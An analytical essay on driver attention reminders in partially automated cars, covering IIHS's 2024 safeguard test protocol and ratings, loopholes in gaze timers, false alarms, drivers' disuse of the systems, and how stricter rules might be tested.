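In March 2024, IIHS began rating the safeguards in partly automated cars. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) describes how it tests the reminders. The tester switches on the automation, looks down at the centre of the steering wheel and holds a foam block the size of a smartphone in both hands, while a colleague in the passenger seat watches the road. The tester repeats this three times, and the worst result counts.

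| Rating for reminders | Alert of two kinds, such as visual and sound | Third kind of alert, or the car starts to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Within 10 seconds | Within 20 seconds |
| Acceptable | Within 15 seconds | Within 30 seconds |
| Marginal | Within 15 seconds | Later or never |
| Poor | Later or never | Any |

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reported overall ratings for 14 systems. Only one, the Lexus Teammate, was rated acceptable, while two were marginal and 11 were poor. The systems did better on attention reminders alone, with four rated good, three acceptable and seven poor, according to IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*.

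| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor |
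| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Autopilot's poor rating for reminders is unsurprising, since the silent stage alone could last 15 seconds in the 2020 Model 3, and it came after the alert-free interval. The rating may not describe current cars, because IIHS tested version 2023.7.10, which predates the December 2023 recall.

BlueCruise got a good rating on this test even though looking at the road for a fifth of a second resets its five-second timer. The tester looks down continuously, so the system easily meets the 10-second limit and the effect of a brief glance is never tested. BlueCruise's poor overall rating came largely from the safety features category, which accounted for 50 of its 73 demerits under IIHS's scoring. That category includes whether drivers can use the automation without a seat belt or with automatic emergency braking switched off. Without those 50 demerits,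 BlueCruise would have been rated acceptable.

As the NTSB notes, the IIHS and Euro NCAP protocols are more stringent than anything American regulators require. But a carmaker could still pass IIHS's test of reminders with a system that is very easy to satisfy. IIHS could fix this by having the tester glance up briefly every few seconds and recording whether an alert still comes.

Other parts of the protocol test for tricks. In one test, the tester attaches an ankle weight of up to five pounds to the steering wheel to imitate a driver's hand. In another, the tester looks ahead while holding the foam block in both hands, and the car has to detect that the hands are occupied, even if it allows hands-free driving. A car that could do this reliably might catch a driver who holds a phone above the wheel, where a gaze camera can register looking at the phone as looking at the road. A good rating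 for driver monitoring requires a car to monitor the eyes, head and hands, and none of the 14 systems got one.

IIHS doesn't appear to have rated any more systems since, as its news releases from May to October 2026 announce none. The ratings also don't affect its best-known award, because the criteria in IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) cover crash tests, headlights and crash prevention, but not attention reminders. A carmaker can therefore win the award with safeguards that IIHS would rate as poor, so it has less reason to improve them.

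### False alarms and annoyance

Stricter rules also trigger alerts for more people who are driving properly. In the ten seconds before first-stage alerts, the Tesla drivers looked somewhere other than the road, windows or mirrors 23% of the time, or about 7 seconds in 30. That is an average, so many of them would sometimes exceed a limit of 10 seconds. In a study by Morando, Gershon and colleagues, Tesla owners looked away from the road 36% of the time with Autopilot on, or nearly 11 seconds in 30. Some of those looks were probably at mirrors, which a sensible rule would exempt. Even so, a typical driver under the rule would have to change habits or put up with many alerts.

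A car could reduce false alarms by taking the traffic into account. AttenD normally measures how long the driver looks away from the road regardless of the traffic, but *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) also tests a version that warns only when the traffic looks risky as well. The paper's own system uses the driver's gaze to estimate how he perceives the traffic and compares this with where the other vehicles are likely to go.

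Matching reminders to the traffic should make them less annoying, and it makes good sense in a car that the driver is steering. It suits partial automation less well, because the car can only judge the traffic it has detected. The car can often brake for a hazard it has detected. The driver's job is to deal with the hazards it misses, and a traffic-aware reminder would not go off for those.

Seat-belt reminders show that drivers can get used to persistent alerts. To get a good rating from IIHS, a car must sound its belt reminder for at least 90 seconds. Motor1's *This Startling Statistic Is Why Seatbelt Reminders Have Gotten So Annoying* reports that nearly 70% of the 2025 models IIHS tested met that standard. Jessica Jermakian of IIHS said that more persistent reminders get people who sometimes wear seat belts to buckle up.

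The comparison with seat belt reminders makes attention reminders look better than they are. Fastening a belt nearly achieves the reminder's goal, but a driver can nudge the wheel without paying attention. Buckling up also silences the reminder for the whole trip, so it is the easiest way to stop the noise. An attention reminder comes back no matter how conscientiously the driver responded to the last one.

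### Drivers who switch the system off

There is little evidence that attention reminders are a major reason drivers stop using the automation, though carmakers may worry that stricter reminders would have this effect. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025), in *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, interviewed 35 American drivers of Level 2 cars about when and why they switched the systems off. They grouped the answers into nine themes, none of which was attention reminders. Drivers complained about abrupt braking and acceleration, doubted that the car would detect things, and found cruise control pointless in a city with a traffic light on every block.

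The interviewers asked about features that didn't work properly and about when people preferred to drive manually, but they did not ask specifically about reminders. Everyone they interviewed had used both features for more than six months, so the sample would have excluded anyone who gave up early because of the alerts. The result suggests that current reminders don't make many regular users stop using the features, but those reminders are mostly lenient.

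In the user survey *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 76% said they switched the automation off when they didn't trust it and 68% when driving was fun, but only 22% when they noticed they were getting sleepy. Most people apparently keep it on when they are least able to supervise it, which is another argument for stricter reminders.

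Drivers who switch off partial automation to avoid reminders may be no less safe, since crash records haven't shown that the system has a clear safety benefit. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios argue that switching off is a safety problem because driver assistance generally detects hazards better than people do. That is a good argument for automatic emergency braking, but this normally stays on when the driver switches off lane centring and cruise control. Carmakers have more to lose when drivers switch off, since they sell these systems as a convenience.

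### Whether drivers would learn the new rules too

Drivers would probably learn any new rule as they learned the old ones, so a rule is best judged by what it allows once a driver knows it perfectly. A fixed timer that resets quickly allows almost continuous inattention. A limit of 10 seconds of looking away in 30 still allows a single 10-second look, during which a car going 65 mph travels about 950 feet, so it also needs a shorter limit on each look.

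No rule about gaze can detect a driver who looks straight ahead and thinks about something else. Stricter camera monitoring might make this more common, if drivers who now pick up a phone out of boredom daydream instead. That would probably still be an improvement, because a daydreaming driver with his eyes on the road has some chance of noticing brake lights.

A carmaker could test the new rule fairly cheaply by using a software update to give it to a random half of its cars. Counting escalated alerts would not be enough, because these fell in the Tesla trial even though drivers seem to have watched the road no more than before. Researchers would have to measure something the rule doesn't reward, such as how quickly drivers respond when the car starts to drift, and measure it again after several weeks, when drivers have had time to learn how to satisfy the rule.
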